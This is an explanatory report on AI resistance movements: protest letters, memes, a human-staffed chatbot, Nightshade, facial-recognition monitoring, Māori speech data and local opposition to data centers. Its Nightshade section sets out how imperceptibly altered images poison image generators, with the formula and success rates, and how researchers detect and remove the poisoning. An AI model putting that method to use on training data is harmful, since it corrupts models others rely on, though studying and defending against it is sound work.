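Staff without a union have won concessions before. In 2018 several thousand Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven, a Pentagon program that used AI to analyze drone footage. About a dozen resigned, and Google let the contract lapse. In 2019 more than 8,700 Amazon employees signed an earlier letter from the same climate group, and many planned a walkout. The day before the walkout, Jeff Bezos promised that the company would reach net-zero emissions by 2040. Engineers were scarce in those years and could credibly threaten to leave. By the time of the 2025 letter, Amazon had just announced 14,000 office job cuts, so a threat to resign put little pressure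 on the company.

Such victories are also easy to reverse. After the Maven protest, Google pledged not to build AI for weapons, but it dropped the pledge in February 2025. Amazon's emissions rose in 2024. The employees who had signed the letters could complain but had no agreement to enforce. By contrast, if IBM stops explaining its pay ratings, JMITU can go back to the commission.

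## Pressure through language, data, everyday use and surveillance

Many entries on the AI Resist List involve actions that anyone can take without joining a union or hiring a lawyer, such as making up an insult, altering a picture before posting it or giving up a chatbot. The people behind them want to change how the public talks about AI, what data companies can use, which products people adopt and how much surveillance they accept. These actions may be too small to have much effect, since more than a billion people use AI. In July 2025, OpenAI said that users were already sending ChatGPT about 2.5 billion prompts a day.

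### "Microslop" and better pictures

The dictionary publisher Merriam-Webster chose "slop," a common word for poor AI output, as its word of the year for 2025. That year, as Microsoft added its AI assistant Copilot to one product after another, annoyed users began to write "Microslop." According to its AI Resist List entry, the word went viral when Microsoft banned it from the Copilot server on Discord, a chat platform, and later shut the server down. Microsoft told reporters that spammers had overwhelmed the server. Either way, the ban gave the joke far more publicity than its fans had managed, because a company banning a word makes an easy news story.

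In March 2026 Microsoft announced that it would remove unnecessary Copilot buttons from Windows programs such as Notepad and Photos. The insult may have contributed to the decision, but users had also been complaining for months about bugs in Windows, and Microsoft presumably knew how often people used the buttons.

The word names one company and one fault, so it at least avoids the vagueness that Luccioni and LaCroix dislike in anti-AI protest. That narrow focus also limits it, because a joke about bad output gets weaker as the output improves and doesn't address how much water a data center uses or what a data worker earns.

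Better Images of AI, the picture library that We and AI coordinates, is aimed at a much smaller group, the editors who choose illustrations. When an editor quickly needs a picture for an article about welfare software, the usual photo agencies offer glowing brains and humanoid robots, so readers see a robot beside a story about a government department's decision. The library offers free pictures that show what AI systems do and the people behind them. Focusing on editors is sensible because a few hundred of them choose the pictures that millions of readers see. But there seems to be no published measurement of how many editors have switched, or whether the new pictures change what readers think about AI.

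The list also includes Memetivism, a series of workshops in which people make memes about AI's environmental impact. The memes go into an online library, though the workshops probably affect their participants most.

### A chatbot with people behind it

On 31 January 2026, residents of Quilicura, a working-class municipality on the edge of Santiago, Chile, ran a website called Quili.AI for twelve hours. It looked like a chatbot, but people typed the answers and local artists drew the pictures. The project answered 25,000 prompts from 68 countries, according to Molnar. The residents wanted users to think about what they give up when they hand a question to a machine, and about the data centers that use water from the area around Quilicura.

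The Associated Press reported that about fifty residents took part. If so, each had to handle a prompt every 86 seconds, all day, so most answers must have been very short or some prompts got none. ChatGPT was receiving 25,000 prompts in less than a second in 2025, so the event's effect on chatbot use was negligible. It did well as publicity, since people in dozens of countries learned of a municipality they had probably never heard of.

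Publicity had already helped Quilicura once. In Harvard Design Magazine's *Minimal Viable Project Architecture*, the architect Marina Otero Verzier recalls that the community asked her, about two years before Quili.AI, to help it negotiate with companies and the government. She persuaded the researcher Kate Crawford to come to Chile, and each of them appeared on the front page of the country's most-read newspaper. The government then invited Otero to join the team drafting its first national plan for data centers. She calls the plan "not perfect," and it should not be credited to one newspaper. Otero had spent years studying data centers, so she could tell officials what to change once they were listening. Without someone who has that expertise, a publicity stunt is more likely to attract attention without changing policy.

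The artist Sam Lavigne makes a similar point with Slow LLM, a browser plugin that makes chatbots respond very slowly. It works only in browsers where it is installed, so chatbot companies lose nothing. Most people who install it probably already have doubts about chatbots or want to annoy a colleague.

Small delays can change habits, though. In 2023 Grüning, Riedel and Lorenz-Spreen published a study of 280 people who used one sec, an app that adds a short wait before opening apps the user has selected, usually social media. Participants gave up on opening a selected app 36 percent of the time, and after six weeks they tried to open it 37 percent less often than at the start. They had chosen the delay because they wanted to cut down. Slow LLM might work equally well for someone who wants to use chatbots less, but there are no comparable figures for it.

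### How Nightshade alters a picture

Mignon Zakuga, who illustrates book covers and video games, lost several would-be clients from her waiting list when they used AI images instead, often in a dark style similar to hers, according to Scientific American's *Artists Are Slipping Anti-AI ‘Poison’ into Their Art. Here’s How It Works*. A journalist reported in The Markup's *Meet Nightshade* (2023) that they had found personal images in a training set whose makers had neither asked nor paid for them. Nightshade, a free program from the University of Chicago, is for people in this position. The University of Michigan's notice and a Mastodon post quoted in PulseAugur's *Karen Hao launches AI Resist List to catalog resistance movements* both name it among the list's entries.

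An image generator learns from captioned pictures. After enough pictures captioned "dog," it connects the word with what those pictures have in common. Shan, Ding and colleagues (2023) noticed in *Nightshade* that most concepts appear in only a small share of a training set. In a popular collection of 600 million captioned pictures, more than 92 percent of concepts each appeared in fewer than 240,000. Someone who wants to spoil what a generator learns about "dragon" therefore needs only enough misleading pictures to outweigh the dragon pictures, not the whole collection.

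The crude method is to post pictures of cats with the caption "dog." When the researchers added 1,000 such pictures to the training data, the models got the targeted concept wrong more than 90 percent of the time. But an automatic check of captions against pictures caught 89 percent of the fakes. Nightshade gets around this check by hiding the cat:

1. The program starts with a real photograph of a dog and an accurate caption.
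2. It has an image model generate a typical picture of a cat.
3. It changes the dog photograph very slightly, over hundreds of rounds, until the model's internal description of it closely resembles that of the cat. A limit on visible change keeps it looking like a dog to people.

In mathematical terms, the program looks for the change δ that minimizes

‖F(x + δ) − F(a)‖² + α · max(LPIPS(δ) − p, 0).

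Here x is the dog photograph, a is the cat picture, and F turns a picture into the numbers the model uses to represent it. The first part measures how far the altered dog photograph's numbers are from the cat picture's. LPIPS estimates how visible the change is to a person, p is the limit the researchers set on that visibility, and α sets the penalty for exceeding it. A model that trains on many of these altered pictures learns to connect the word "dog" with the features of a cat.

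Shan and colleagues tested this on four models, one of which they trained from scratch. The attack succeeded 70 to 80 percent of the time with 50 altered pictures and more than 84 percent of the time with 200. The damage spread to related words, so spoiling "dog" also spoiled "puppy" and "husky." When the researchers attacked 250 concepts in one model with 100 pictures each, the model's pictures for unrelated requests such as "a person" also became noticeably worse. The model then scored worse on standard measures of quality than a generator from 2017.

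These results are from 2023 and come from small-scale tests. The three existing models each received only 100,000 new pictures, so 100 altered ones made up 0.1 percent of the new material. The researchers also found that the number needed rises in proportion to the number of clean pictures, and averages about 2 percent of the clean pictures related to the concept. If dogs appear in 600,000 pictures, as in the big collection, an attack would need around 12,000 altered ones in the training set. Artists could produce that many, but they would have to do so deliberately. The researchers suggest that copyright owners coordinate. Disney, for example, could alter its pictures of Cinderella and agree with other owners on how to treat mermaids.

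Nightshade also can't undo earlier training. Ben Zhao, who led the team, described it to Michigan Public (2023) as "a small poison pill inside an artwork," meant to break future models. The clients Zakuga lost were using models that already existed.

### How researchers removed the protection

The American Genius quotes Nightshade's developers as calling it "unlikely to stay future proof over long periods of time." In *Meet Nightshade*, the technologist Ben Werdmuller (2023) called the contest an "unwinnable arms race," in which each tool leads to a countermeasure and then another tool.

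In August 2025, Foerster, Behrouzi and colleagues introduced a countermeasure, *LightShed* (2025), that detected 99.98 percent of Nightshade pictures without wrongly flagging any clean ones, and could then remove the alterations. They used the public protection tools to make their own altered pictures and trained a network to reproduce only the added pattern. The network estimates the pattern in a new picture, and if a measure of the pattern's complexity passes a threshold, the program treats the picture as altered and subtracts the pattern. *Interpreting Structured Perturbations in Image Protection Methods for Diffusion Models* (2025) attributes this success to the regularity of the alterations, which resemble one another much more than they need to. Less regular alterations might be harder to learn.

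This weakness is difficult to design around because artists must be able to download a protection tool to use it, and an AI company can then download it too and make as many training examples as it likes. Nightshade and its sister program Glaze, which hinders the copying of an artist's style, had a combined total of almost nine million downloads by the summer of 2025, according to the University of Cambridge. Foerster's team said it wanted to help artists get better tools, and that artists should know they were still at risk in the meantime.

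By 2026 an attacker no longer needed a special program to remove a picture's protection. In *Off-The-Shelf Image-to-Image Models Are All You Need...*, Pleimling, Abdullah and colleagues (2026) gave protected pictures to ordinary image models with instructions such as "Denoise the image." This removed the protection in eight case studies covering six kinds of scheme. Nightshade wasn't among them, so the result doesn't directly show that this method defeats it, though the principle is similar. The researchers also tried and failed to build protection that would survive their attack. One watermark held up better against denoising because its designers had put it in the picture's broad patterns rather than its fine detail, but trimming 0.7 percent off the picture destroyed it.

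Pleimling and colleagues point out that artists get only one chance to protect a picture, because once it is online, anyone can save it and wait for a better tool to remove the protection. *How Well Is My Artwork Protected?* (2026) found that the strength of protection against style copying varies a lot between artworks, so artists also can't rely on a scheme's average performance. It proposes adjusting the method and strength to each picture, but does not establish which methods survive a determined attempt at removal.

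Shan and colleagues argued that if companies can detect Nightshade pictures, they will presumably leave them out of their training data, which is what the artist wanted. That was a good argument when companies could only detect the alterations, but a company that can also remove them has no technical reason to leave the pictures out. It would still have to pay to check billions of pictures, and it could hardly claim afterward that it didn't know the artist objected. Nightshade may therefore be more useful as a clear public objection than as a way to damage models. No AI company has said publicly that it had to discard a model because of Nightshade.

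### A school in Hong Kong

At South Island School in Hong Kong, students and teachers are trying to get large technology companies out of their classrooms, according to Ruth and Meyers. They are testing alternatives such as Pixelfed, an open-source photo-sharing service similar to Instagram. Many organizations run their own Pixelfed servers, and users can follow people on other servers, so no single company controls the network.

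A student who quits Instagram on her own loses touch with her friends, which is why most people who dislike a platform stay on it. A school can move a whole class at once. It also chooses software for successive classes, so its decision affects more people than one student quitting. But Pixelfed replaces Instagram, not ChatGPT, so a student who posts her photographs there may still have a chatbot write her history essay. The trial also has no published results, and its success will depend on which app the students open at home.

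Digital Independence Day, which began in Germany, tries to help adults make the same change. On the first Sunday of each month, volunteers in Germany and elsewhere hold workshops on how to switch to alternatives to the big platforms. Many people would like to switch but don't know how to move their contacts and files, and the workshops address this. The volunteers could easily count how many visitors still use the new service six months later, which would be useful to know.

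### Watching the police in Brazil

O Panóptico, a project of the Center for Studies on Security and Citizenship in Rio de Janeiro, monitors how Brazilian police use facial recognition. Camera systems compare the faces of passersby with photographs of wanted people and alert officers to likely matches. Passersby haven't agreed to this and can't opt out, so they can't boycott it. O Panóptico's researchers instead collect information that officials don't readily publish, such as where the systems are, what they cost and whom the police arrest. In 2025 they counted 376 active facial recognition projects, which could cover about 83 million people, around 40 percent of the population.

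Independent monitoring is important because even an accurate system can produce mostly false alarms. Suppose cameras scan a million people, 100 of whom are wanted. If the system finds 90 of the 100 but wrongly flags one in a thousand of the others, officers get about 1,090 alerts, about 1,000 of them false. If the police publish only the 90 arrests, the system will look very successful.

The network of security researchers from which O Panóptico grew found 151 arrests based on facial recognition in 2019. It knew the race of only 42 of the people arrested, about 90 percent of whom were Black. Because the sample is small and Brazilian police also arrest Black people disproportionately without cameras, the figure can't show how much the software added to the disparity.

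Officials do sometimes back down. In April 2024, police in the state of Sergipe pulled a young Black man out of the crowd at a football final because a facial recognition system had mistaken him for a fugitive. His video about it spread widely, and the state suspended its use of the technology. The video was probably the main reason, but researchers had been collecting such cases for years, which let critics show that the mistake was not an isolated one. The number of systems nationwide has kept growing.

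### Te Hiku Media and permacomputing

Te Hiku Media is a Māori broadcaster in the far north of New Zealand. It had decades of recordings in te reo Māori and wanted software to transcribe them, since few people had the time and the fluency to do it by hand. Training the software required many short recordings matched with text, so in 2018 Te Hiku Media asked the public to read phrases aloud. Within ten days, about 2,500 people had made some 200,000 recordings, totaling 310 hours.

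People recorded their voices to help the language, and Te Hiku regards itself as the guardian of the recordings rather than their owner. Its license allows others to use the data only for projects that respect Māori values and benefit Māori people. When the American company Lionbridge offered $45 an hour for recordings of the language, Te Hiku refused. The refusal cost it little, since its 310 hours would have earned less than $14,000. A sale would have let outsiders use the recordings to build products and sell them back to Māori speakers.

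The first model was about 86 percent accurate. By 2024 Te Hiku reported 92 percent for te reo Māori and 82 percent for speech that mixes it with English, which is how many people talk. If the figures measure word accuracy, a transcript of te reo Māori has about eight errors in every hundred words. Such a transcript is good enough for searching an archive, but an editor has to correct it before publishing it.

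Te Hiku comes closest to disproving the view that useful AI requires taking everyone's data, though its engineers relied on Nvidia's chips and free software to train the later model. One group's refusal also doesn't bind others. OpenAI trained its speech recognition model Whisper, released in 2022, on 680,000 hours of audio from the internet, including more than 1,300 hours that it classed as Māori. Te Hiku objected strongly, but its license covered only its own recordings.

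Just over 200,000 people speak te reo Māori, so the tool could never match ChatGPT in size. It is better judged by whether speakers of other small languages can copy the method. They would need recordings, engineers and, perhaps hardest to get, an organization that people trust with their voices.

Permacomputing is a more radical alternative. The Finnish programmer and artist Ville-Matias Heikkilä proposed it in 2020, taking the name from permaculture, a way of farming that tries to work with natural systems. Its followers keep old machines running, write software that needs little memory and power, and ask whether a task needs a computer at all. A typical project is a website hosted on a ten-year-old laptop powered by a solar panel.

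Permacomputing is almost the opposite of "scale at all costs." It can work well for personal websites, but large language models need far more computing power than its followers would accept. They would reply that many people don't need such a model. That may be true of someone who uses a chatbot to write birthday greetings, but hardly of a programmer who uses one to do a day's work in an hour. There is no good estimate of how many people practice permacomputing or how much energy they have saved.

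### Small acts and a billion users

The programmer Alice Cecile dislikes the AI industry as much as many people on the list do, but doubts that refusal can beat it. In *AI sucks. Hating it is not enough*, Cecile (2026) argues that people can't uninvent AI or "boycott it out of existence," and can barely regulate it. Such efforts might help, she writes, but "they will not *work*." She wants critics to accept that the technology is coming and to fight over what it becomes.

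Pew Research Center surveys of American adults support her doubts about habits. The share who were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life rose from 37 percent in 2021 to 50 percent in 2025, while the share who had ever used ChatGPT rose from 18 percent in 2023 to 34 percent in 2025. Someone who laughs at "Microslop" may still ask Copilot to summarize a meeting, particularly if their employer expects it.

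Hao's defense of such acts doesn't depend on mass refusal. In the last chapter of *Empire of AI*, as Hauptfleisch summarizes it, she names three areas where citizens can resist: knowledge, resources and influence. Influence includes challenging the claim that AI is inevitable. *Resisting, Refusing, Reclaiming, Reimagining* similarly argues that stories of inevitable AI weaken people's sense that they can act. On this view, a joke or a human chatbot succeeds if it makes someone realize that AI isn't inevitable, even if she keeps using ChatGPT. Such beliefs do affect what people do. Laiba Rehman, a student profiled in Huck's *The people fighting back against an AI future*, put her degree on hold to volunteer for the campaign group Pause AI because she thinks there is still time to change course. However, she came to activism through fear of human extinction rather than through art.

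Some experimental evidence suggests that people follow a minority if they think it is growing. In 2017 the psychologists Gregg Sparkman and Gregory Walton told some customers in a café line that 30 percent of Americans had started to eat less meat. Of these customers, 34 percent ordered a meatless lunch, compared with 17 percent of those told that 30 percent of Americans make an effort to eat less meat. A list of people who have begun to resist AI might work the same way. But lunch is easy to change, and some later attempts to repeat the effect failed.

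Nobody seems to have tested whether reading the AI Resist List, or seeing any of the projects on it, changes what people believe or do. It wouldn't be hard to show the list to half of a large group, show the other half an ordinary article about AI, and ask everyone a month later how much say they think the public has and which AI products they used that week. If the two halves differed in how much say they think the public has but not in which products they used, Hao and Cecile would both have been right.

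## How local opposition stops or delays a data center

AI companies can't build data centers as freely as they release chatbots, because towns and counties in the United States decide most of what people may build on private land. Even a president who wants more data centers therefore has limited control over local delays, according to Data Center Watch's *$64 billion of data center projects have been blocked or delayed*. Data Center Watch, a project of the security company 10a Labs, tracks opposition to data centers and sells detailed reports about it.

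### The approvals a project needs

A developer usually begins with an option, a contract that lets it buy land later at a fixed price. It may negotiate through a company with an unfamiliar name and ask officials to sign nondisclosure agreements, so neighbors often first hear of a project when it appears on a meeting agenda.

A zoning code divides a town into districts and lists what people may build in each. If the code allows data centers "by right," officials must approve any plan that meets the written standards, and neighbors have few grounds to object. Otherwise the developer needs a rezoning or a special permit, which elected officials can refuse. Opponents therefore often try to change the code itself. Loudoun County, Virginia, which has the world's largest concentration of data centers, allowed them by right in some districts until March 2025, when its supervisors voted to require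 a public hearing and their own approval for new ones.

Other public bodies handle most of the remaining approvals:

| Approval | Who usually decides | What residents can do |
|---|---|---|
| Rezoning or special permit | Town council or county board, on a planning commission's advice | Speak at hearings, vote out officials, sue over procedure |
| Air permit for generators or a power plant on the site | State environment agency | Send comments, ask for a hearing, challenge the pollution estimates |
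| Grid connection, substations and power lines | Utility and state utility commission | Take part in the commission's cases |
| Water | Local utility or state water office | Contest a well permit or supply contract |
| Tax terms | County board or state legislature | Demand the figures, challenge the vote in court |

The arguments that help residents depend on who is making the decision. County commissioners who vote on a rezoning have wide discretion and may refuse because their constituents dislike the project. A state agency generally has to issue an air permit to anyone who meets the pollution limits, so complaints about billionaires won't help at its hearing, but pointing out a mistake in the developer's emission estimates might.

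A project that wins one approval can still be delayed at the next. In Fairfax County, Virginia, neighbors got planners to defer a Starwood Capital data center indefinitely in 2022. The company applied again, and in September 2024 the county supervisors gave initial approval. But the building needed a new substation and power lines near homes, so the opponents shifted their focus to those. Some developers avoid the wait for a grid connection by building their own power plants, but Data Center Watch expects that to attract more opposition.

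### Zoning changes, recalls and lawsuits

Residents of Peculiar, a small city south of Kansas City, Missouri, stopped Diode Ventures from building a $1.5 billion data center there by persuading the city to change its zoning code. A group called Don't Dump Data in Peculiar objected to the project's appearance, noise and likely effect on property values. In August 2024 the city's elected board sent the proposal back to its planners, and in October the city removed data centers from the code. That left Diode without a permit to apply for. Refusing the proposal would have stopped only Diode, but the code change also blocked other developers, although a later board could put data centers back.

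Some opponents have replaced the officials who supported a project. In June 2023, voters in Cascade Locks, Oregon, a town of about 1,400 people, recalled two port authority officials who had supported a $100 million project by Roundhouse Digital Infrastructure. Residents worried about utility rates and doubted the developer's credibility. The new board canceled the project the next month. A recall removes an official before the end of a term, usually after opponents collect enough signatures to force a special election. Recalls are much easier in a town where a few hundred votes can decide the result. In Warrenton, Virginia, voters waited for the regular election in November 2024 and voted out every council member who had supported an Amazon data center.

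The fight over the Prince William Digital Gateway, also in Virginia, has lasted much longer. QTS and Compass Datacenters planned a $24.7 billion complex beside the Manassas battlefield. In June 2023 the chair of the county board, Ann Wheeler, lost her party's primary to Deshundra Jefferson, who opposed the project. That December, weeks before Jefferson took office, the outgoing board approved the rezoning anyway after a meeting that ran for more than a day.

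A judge dismissed one of the opponents' lawsuits in October 2024, and the plaintiffs appealed. In another, a judge voided the rezonings in August 2025 because the county had not given the public proper notice of the hearing. The developers appealed that ruling.

Courts usually leave it to elected officials to judge whether a data center would be noisy or spoil a battlefield, and the August ruling didn't depend on either question. Plaintiffs therefore look for a step that the officials skipped. A board that still wants the project can often take that step and vote again, so a lawsuit helps most when voters have replaced the board in the meantime, as they had in Prince William.

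### Project Jupiter in New Mexico

The lawsuit on the AI Resist List, which concerns Project Jupiter, is also about procedure. BorderPlex Digital Assets and Stack Infrastructure are building the project, a campus of four data centers in Santa Teresa, New Mexico, near the Mexican border, for Oracle and OpenAI. According to WNYC's *Worries over water*, it covers 1,400 acres, would use 2.5 gigawatts of electricity (enough for more than half of New Mexico), and could cost $165 billion if the developers reach their goal.

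In September and October 2025, the commissioners of Doña Ana County passed three ordinances to support the project. The most important authorized $165 billion in industrial revenue bonds. Banks, not the county, are financing the project. The Albuquerque Journal's *Judge* explains that the county holds title to the property and equipment and leases them back to the developers until the bonds mature. This exempts the developers from property tax for 30 years. In return, they will pay the county $360 million, an average of $12 million a year. The county also granted a break on the state's version of sales tax in exchange for $50 million for water and sewage works and promises of jobs.

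The New Mexico Environmental Law Center sued the county that October on behalf of the Empowerment Congress of Doña Ana County, a community organization, and two residents, according to KVIA's *Doña Ana County Commissioners sued over Project Jupiter support*. The residents, Vivian Fuller and José Saldaña Jr., work for the organization. Fuller had already spoken at two of the hearings, according to the *Petition for Writ of Certiorari* (2025), which asks a court to review the commissioners' decision.

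The plaintiffs argue that the developers' applications were incomplete, so the commissioners voted without weighing factors the law required them to consider, including the effect on air quality and how much property tax the county was giving up. The plaintiffs are not asking the court to decide whether Project Jupiter is good for the county. The county's lawyer replied that people who dislike the decision should respond by voting, and the project became an issue in two commission races in 2026.

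Judge Jennifer DeLaney refused to dismiss the case and ordered the county to produce its full record. She also refused to suspend the tax incentives during the case, so construction could continue. An Oracle subsidiary had told the court that the incentives were a "pre-requisite" for the project and that halting them could stop construction. The company had reason to stress this, since judges hesitate to put people out of work. If the plaintiffs win, the commissioners might be able to vote on the incentives again with better information.

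The county has faced other lawsuits too. In February 2026 the law center filed a second case, over the commissioners' closed session shortly before the September vote. A resident also filed a petition, which a judge dismissed that month but allowed him to amend. In June a judge dismissed a lawsuit over the project but allowed it to be refiled, and an open government group filed its own suit, according to KSFR's *New Mexico judge dismisses Project Jupiter data center lawsuit* (2026).

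So far, the developers have had more trouble with permits than with the bond lawsuit. They planned to build two gas-fired power plants on the site. The state received more than 7,000 comments about the plants, and two state lawmakers asked for a public hearing. The environment secretary agreed, and the state moved its decision from 22 April to 21 July 2026, News From The States reported. The developers then switched their plans to fuel cells, which make electricity from gas without burning it. The fuel cells still need gas delivered to the site, and in July the state's land commissioner refused for the second time to let the developers run part of a pipeline across state land, according to KANW's *NM Environment Department schedules October hearing for Project Jupiter air quality permit* (2026).

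Opponents had their biggest success on 23 August, when the New Mexico Supreme Court paused both the air permit and a water permit (KRWG 2026, *NM Supreme Court pauses Project Jupiter permits*). New Energy Economy, an environmental group, had complained that the hearing officer brought the air hearing forward and denied its requests for evidence. It called this a "trial by ambush," according to Searchlight New Mexico. A second group, the Center for Biological Diversity, had challenged a well that supplied millions of gallons of fresh water for construction, and it announced that use of the water had to stop at once (2026, *New Mexico Supreme Court Pauses Illegal Water Use for Project Jupiter Construction*). The state attorney general supported both petitions, arguing that state agencies had cut corners for the project (Lopez 2026, *New Mexico DOJ files support for Project Jupiter permit petitions*).

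The success lasted less than four weeks. On 17 September the court unanimously rejected both challenges, as KUNM's *FRI* (2026) reported, and the builders got their groundwater back.

Project Jupiter's developers still had no air permit. In October the participants argued over a timetable that Searchlight New Mexico's *Tensions increase over tight timeline for Project Jupiter's air quality permit* (2026) calls unrealistic. Then the developers joined the state in asking for a later hearing. Gentin's *State, developers ask to delay public hearing on Project Jupiter air* (2026) reports that this was the first time they had wanted to delay the permit, and that the buildings they had already put up still had no power.

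Project Jupiter is therefore behind schedule but far from cancelled. Its opponents contributed to the delay by filing comments and petitions that lengthened the permit process. The developers also made themselves vulnerable by putting up buildings before they had permission to power them. An extra month of hearings costs a developer much more when finished buildings sit without power than when the site is empty.

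### Google's data center in Canelones

The list's other data center campaign mainly sought information. In 2021, Google bought land in Canelones, near Uruguay's capital, Montevideo. Its first data center design would have used 7.6 million liters of drinking water a day for cooling. The public learned this only after Daniel Pena, a university researcher, took the environment ministry to court to get the figure. The news spread in 2023, during a severe drought in which Montevideo's tap water turned salty. Google later switched to air cooling, which uses much less water but usually more electricity.

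Movimiento por un Uruguay Sustentable, an environmental movement, ran an online campaign for more openness about the project. Molnar writes that the organizers wanted to know how the data center would affect local air, what the area would gain beyond 50 promised jobs, and what the demand for rare earths would do to communities elsewhere. Google could answer the first question fairly easily by publishing the expected emissions of its backup generators, but the question about rare earths is much harder because it would have to trace the metals in its equipment through several countries.

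The campaign didn't stop the data center. Google began construction in August 2024 and put its investment at more than $850 million. Uruguayans did get a design that needs less water, though Pena's lawsuit and the drought probably contributed more to that than the later campaign. They had fewer opportunities to intervene than the residents of Peculiar. The environment ministry handled the main review, and voters were unlikely to choose a national government because of one data center.

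### Moratoria, from towns to states

A moratorium is a temporary legal halt to approving or building new data centers. It gives officials time to write rules on noise, water or distance from homes before they judge an application. The US Supreme Court made this easier in 2002, when it held that a 32-month halt to building around Lake Tahoe didn't automatically oblige the government to compensate landowners. A local government that stops construction for a year or two while it writes rules is therefore in a fairly strong legal position.

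Towns once adopted moratoria mainly in response to a particular proposal. Some now act before they have one, as Data Center Watch (2026), in *Briefing 09/24/2026*, describes:

- Santa Fe County adopted New Mexico's first preemptive moratorium on 30 June 2026, halting new construction for 18 months.
- Harpersville, Alabama, stopped for six months after developers approached neighboring communities.
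- Independence County, Arkansas, stopped through 2031 because its water supply is limited.
- Superior, Wisconsin, stopped for a year after Google proposed a $2 billion data center in Hermantown, across the state line in Minnesota.

The main weakness of a local moratorium is that it applies only in the town that passes it. Superior's decision doesn't bind Hermantown, for example. A neighboring town can accept the data center and collect the taxes, while both towns get the extra traffic or demand for power.

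A state can prevent this within its borders. Legislators filed more than 300 data center bills in the first six weeks of 2026, and lawmakers in 14 states proposed statewide moratoria, according to Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026*. Maine nearly enacted one in April, when its legislature passed a halt until November 2027 on data centers that need 20 megawatts or more. Governor Janet Mills, a Democrat, vetoed the bill because it made no exception for a project at a closed paper mill in the town of Jay, and the legislature failed to override her. Jay had lost its biggest employer, and the proposed data center was a chance to replace some of the jobs.

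New York went further when Governor Kathy Hochul, also a Democrat, launched the first statewide moratorium on new hyperscale data centers. It lasts a year, and the state has already issued development guidelines. In Texas, Republican Governor Greg Abbott ordered a pause on new grid connections and an audit of projects. His order doesn't ban construction, but a data center without a grid connection needs another source of power, as Project Jupiter does.

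Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez proposed a national moratorium in March 2026. It would stop developers from moving a project to a friendlier state and bar exports of AI chips and other computing equipment to countries without similar safeguards. Congress hasn't passed it, and President Trump would almost certainly veto it.

### How developers and Washington respond

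Developers also use the courts. In September 2025 the board of Saline Township, a farming community in Michigan, refused to rezone land for a data center that Related Digital planned for Oracle and OpenAI. The company and the landowners sued within days. They argued that Saline had violated a Michigan law that bars townships from completely excluding a lawful land use when there is a demonstrated need for it. The township settled the next month and let the project go ahead. In return, the developer promised about $14 million for fire departments, farmland preservation and other local purposes.

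Saline's residents persuaded their board to vote no, but they still got a data center. The case would worry any small town that wants to copy Peculiar. In a state with such a law, a complete ban may be easier to challenge than strict limits on noise and location. A town may also settle a case it could win because it can't afford to lose to a company with a multibillion-dollar project.

Another response is to redesign the project so that it needs fewer approvals. DC Blox withdrew a $500 million proposal in Henrico County, Virginia, in November 2024 after planners and residents raised concerns about noise and appearance. Three months later it proposed a single-story building a third of the size and farther from homes. The new building was on a part of the site that didn't need rezoning, so the company avoided the vote it was most likely to lose. Developers can also try again nearby, as Tract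 did in Buckeye, Arizona.

Companies also offer money and jobs. In *Oracle Advances American AI Innovation and Local Economic Prosperity in New Mexico*, Pitcock (2026), an Oracle executive, promises Doña Ana County "high-quality jobs, sustainable infrastructure, and long-term economic benefits." A promise in a blog post is worth much less to the county than a contractual payment it can enforce. In January 2026, Microsoft responded to a common complaint by promising not to ask towns for property tax reductions. Payments and taxes can satisfy residents who think the town is getting a bad deal, but they do little for those who expect noise from cooling fans all night.

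The federal government has mostly tried to speed up data center construction. In July 2025 Trump signed an order to accelerate federal permits for large data centers and open federal land to them. But many projects on private land need few federal permits. And when Trump told his advisers in December 2025 to draft a law overriding state AI regulation, he told them to leave state laws on data center infrastructure alone, apart from general permitting reforms.

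Congress could do more to speed up data center permitting. Heatmap News' *A Giant Data Center Offers a Permitting Reform Test Case* (2026) considers how a permitting bill, the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act, would affect the Project Jupiter data center. States issue most air permits under federal law, so Congress could simplify that process. It would have a harder time making New Mexico open its own land to a gas pipeline or settling whether county commissioners followed state law.

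Trump has also attacked the opponents' motives, calling their movement a "China PR thing." Experts told PolitiFact that this was exaggerated, according to an article included in Data Center Watch's September briefing. Foreign accounts may well spread posts against data centers, as they do on most divisive subjects. But the people of Peculiar didn't need foreign influence to oppose a noisy building next door.

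### Who opposes data centers?

The movement has grown quickly, even if some of the groups counted are just a few neighbors with a social media page. By March 2025, Data Center Watch had identified at least 142 opposition groups in 24 states, including 42 in Virginia. A year later, it found active groups in 49 states, and the number of groups had more than doubled in the three months since the end of 2025. A wider search may explain part of the geographic spread, because the first count covered only the 28 states where the largest companies were planning big projects.

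Hao says this opposition "really does cut across political lines." Data Center Watch examined the public statements of elected officials in districts where developers were considering large projects. Of the officials who opposed a project, 55 percent were Republicans and 45 percent were Democrats.

The figures don't show that Republicans are more likely to object. Large data center projects tend to be in Republican states, where Republicans hold more of the offices. Suppose 65 of 100 officials in these districts are Republicans and 20 of the 100 oppose a project. A 55–45 split among the opponents would mean 11 Republicans and 9 Democrats, or 17 percent of the Republican officials and 26 percent of the Democratic ones. The count also dates from early 2025, before data centers became a major national issue.

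Republican and Democratic officials often object to data centers for different reasons. Republicans tend to raise tax breaks and strain on the grid, while Democrats emphasize the environment and resource use. They can easily vote together against a rezoning, but they might split if the developer offered to pay full taxes, because that would address only the Republicans' objection to tax breaks.

Polls also suggest broad opposition, but the results depend on the wording. Gallup asked about AI data centers in people's own area and found 71 percent opposed. Data Center Watch cites an earlier survey in which most Americans supported building data centers in the abstract but were skeptical of projects in their communities. These views are compatible, since a person may want the services but prefer that the data center be built in another county. Republicans in the Economist/YouGov survey were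 almost as likely as the public as a whole to think AI was moving too fast.

Whether Hao is right that 80 percent of Americans are concerned about AI depends on what counts as concern. When Pew asked in 2025 how people felt about the growing use of AI in daily life, 50 percent were more concerned than excited, 38 percent were equally concerned and excited, and 10 percent were more excited than concerned. Hao's figure is reasonable, if a little low, when people with mixed feelings are included, but much too high if "concerned" means more concerned than excited. The figure also doesn't measure opposition to data centers, since a parent who worries about chatbots in school may not care where the servers are.

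Elections are a tougher test of opposition than polls because voters have to weigh data centers against everything else, though some voters could decide on the subject directly. Data Center Watch counted 17 ballot measures related to data centers that had advanced in the 2026 election cycle and ten that had failed to advance. They dealt with matters such as zoning, noise, water, and whether voters must approve new projects. Requiring voter approval would add a risky step for developers, because a company can negotiate with a few commissioners but not with tens of thousands of voters.

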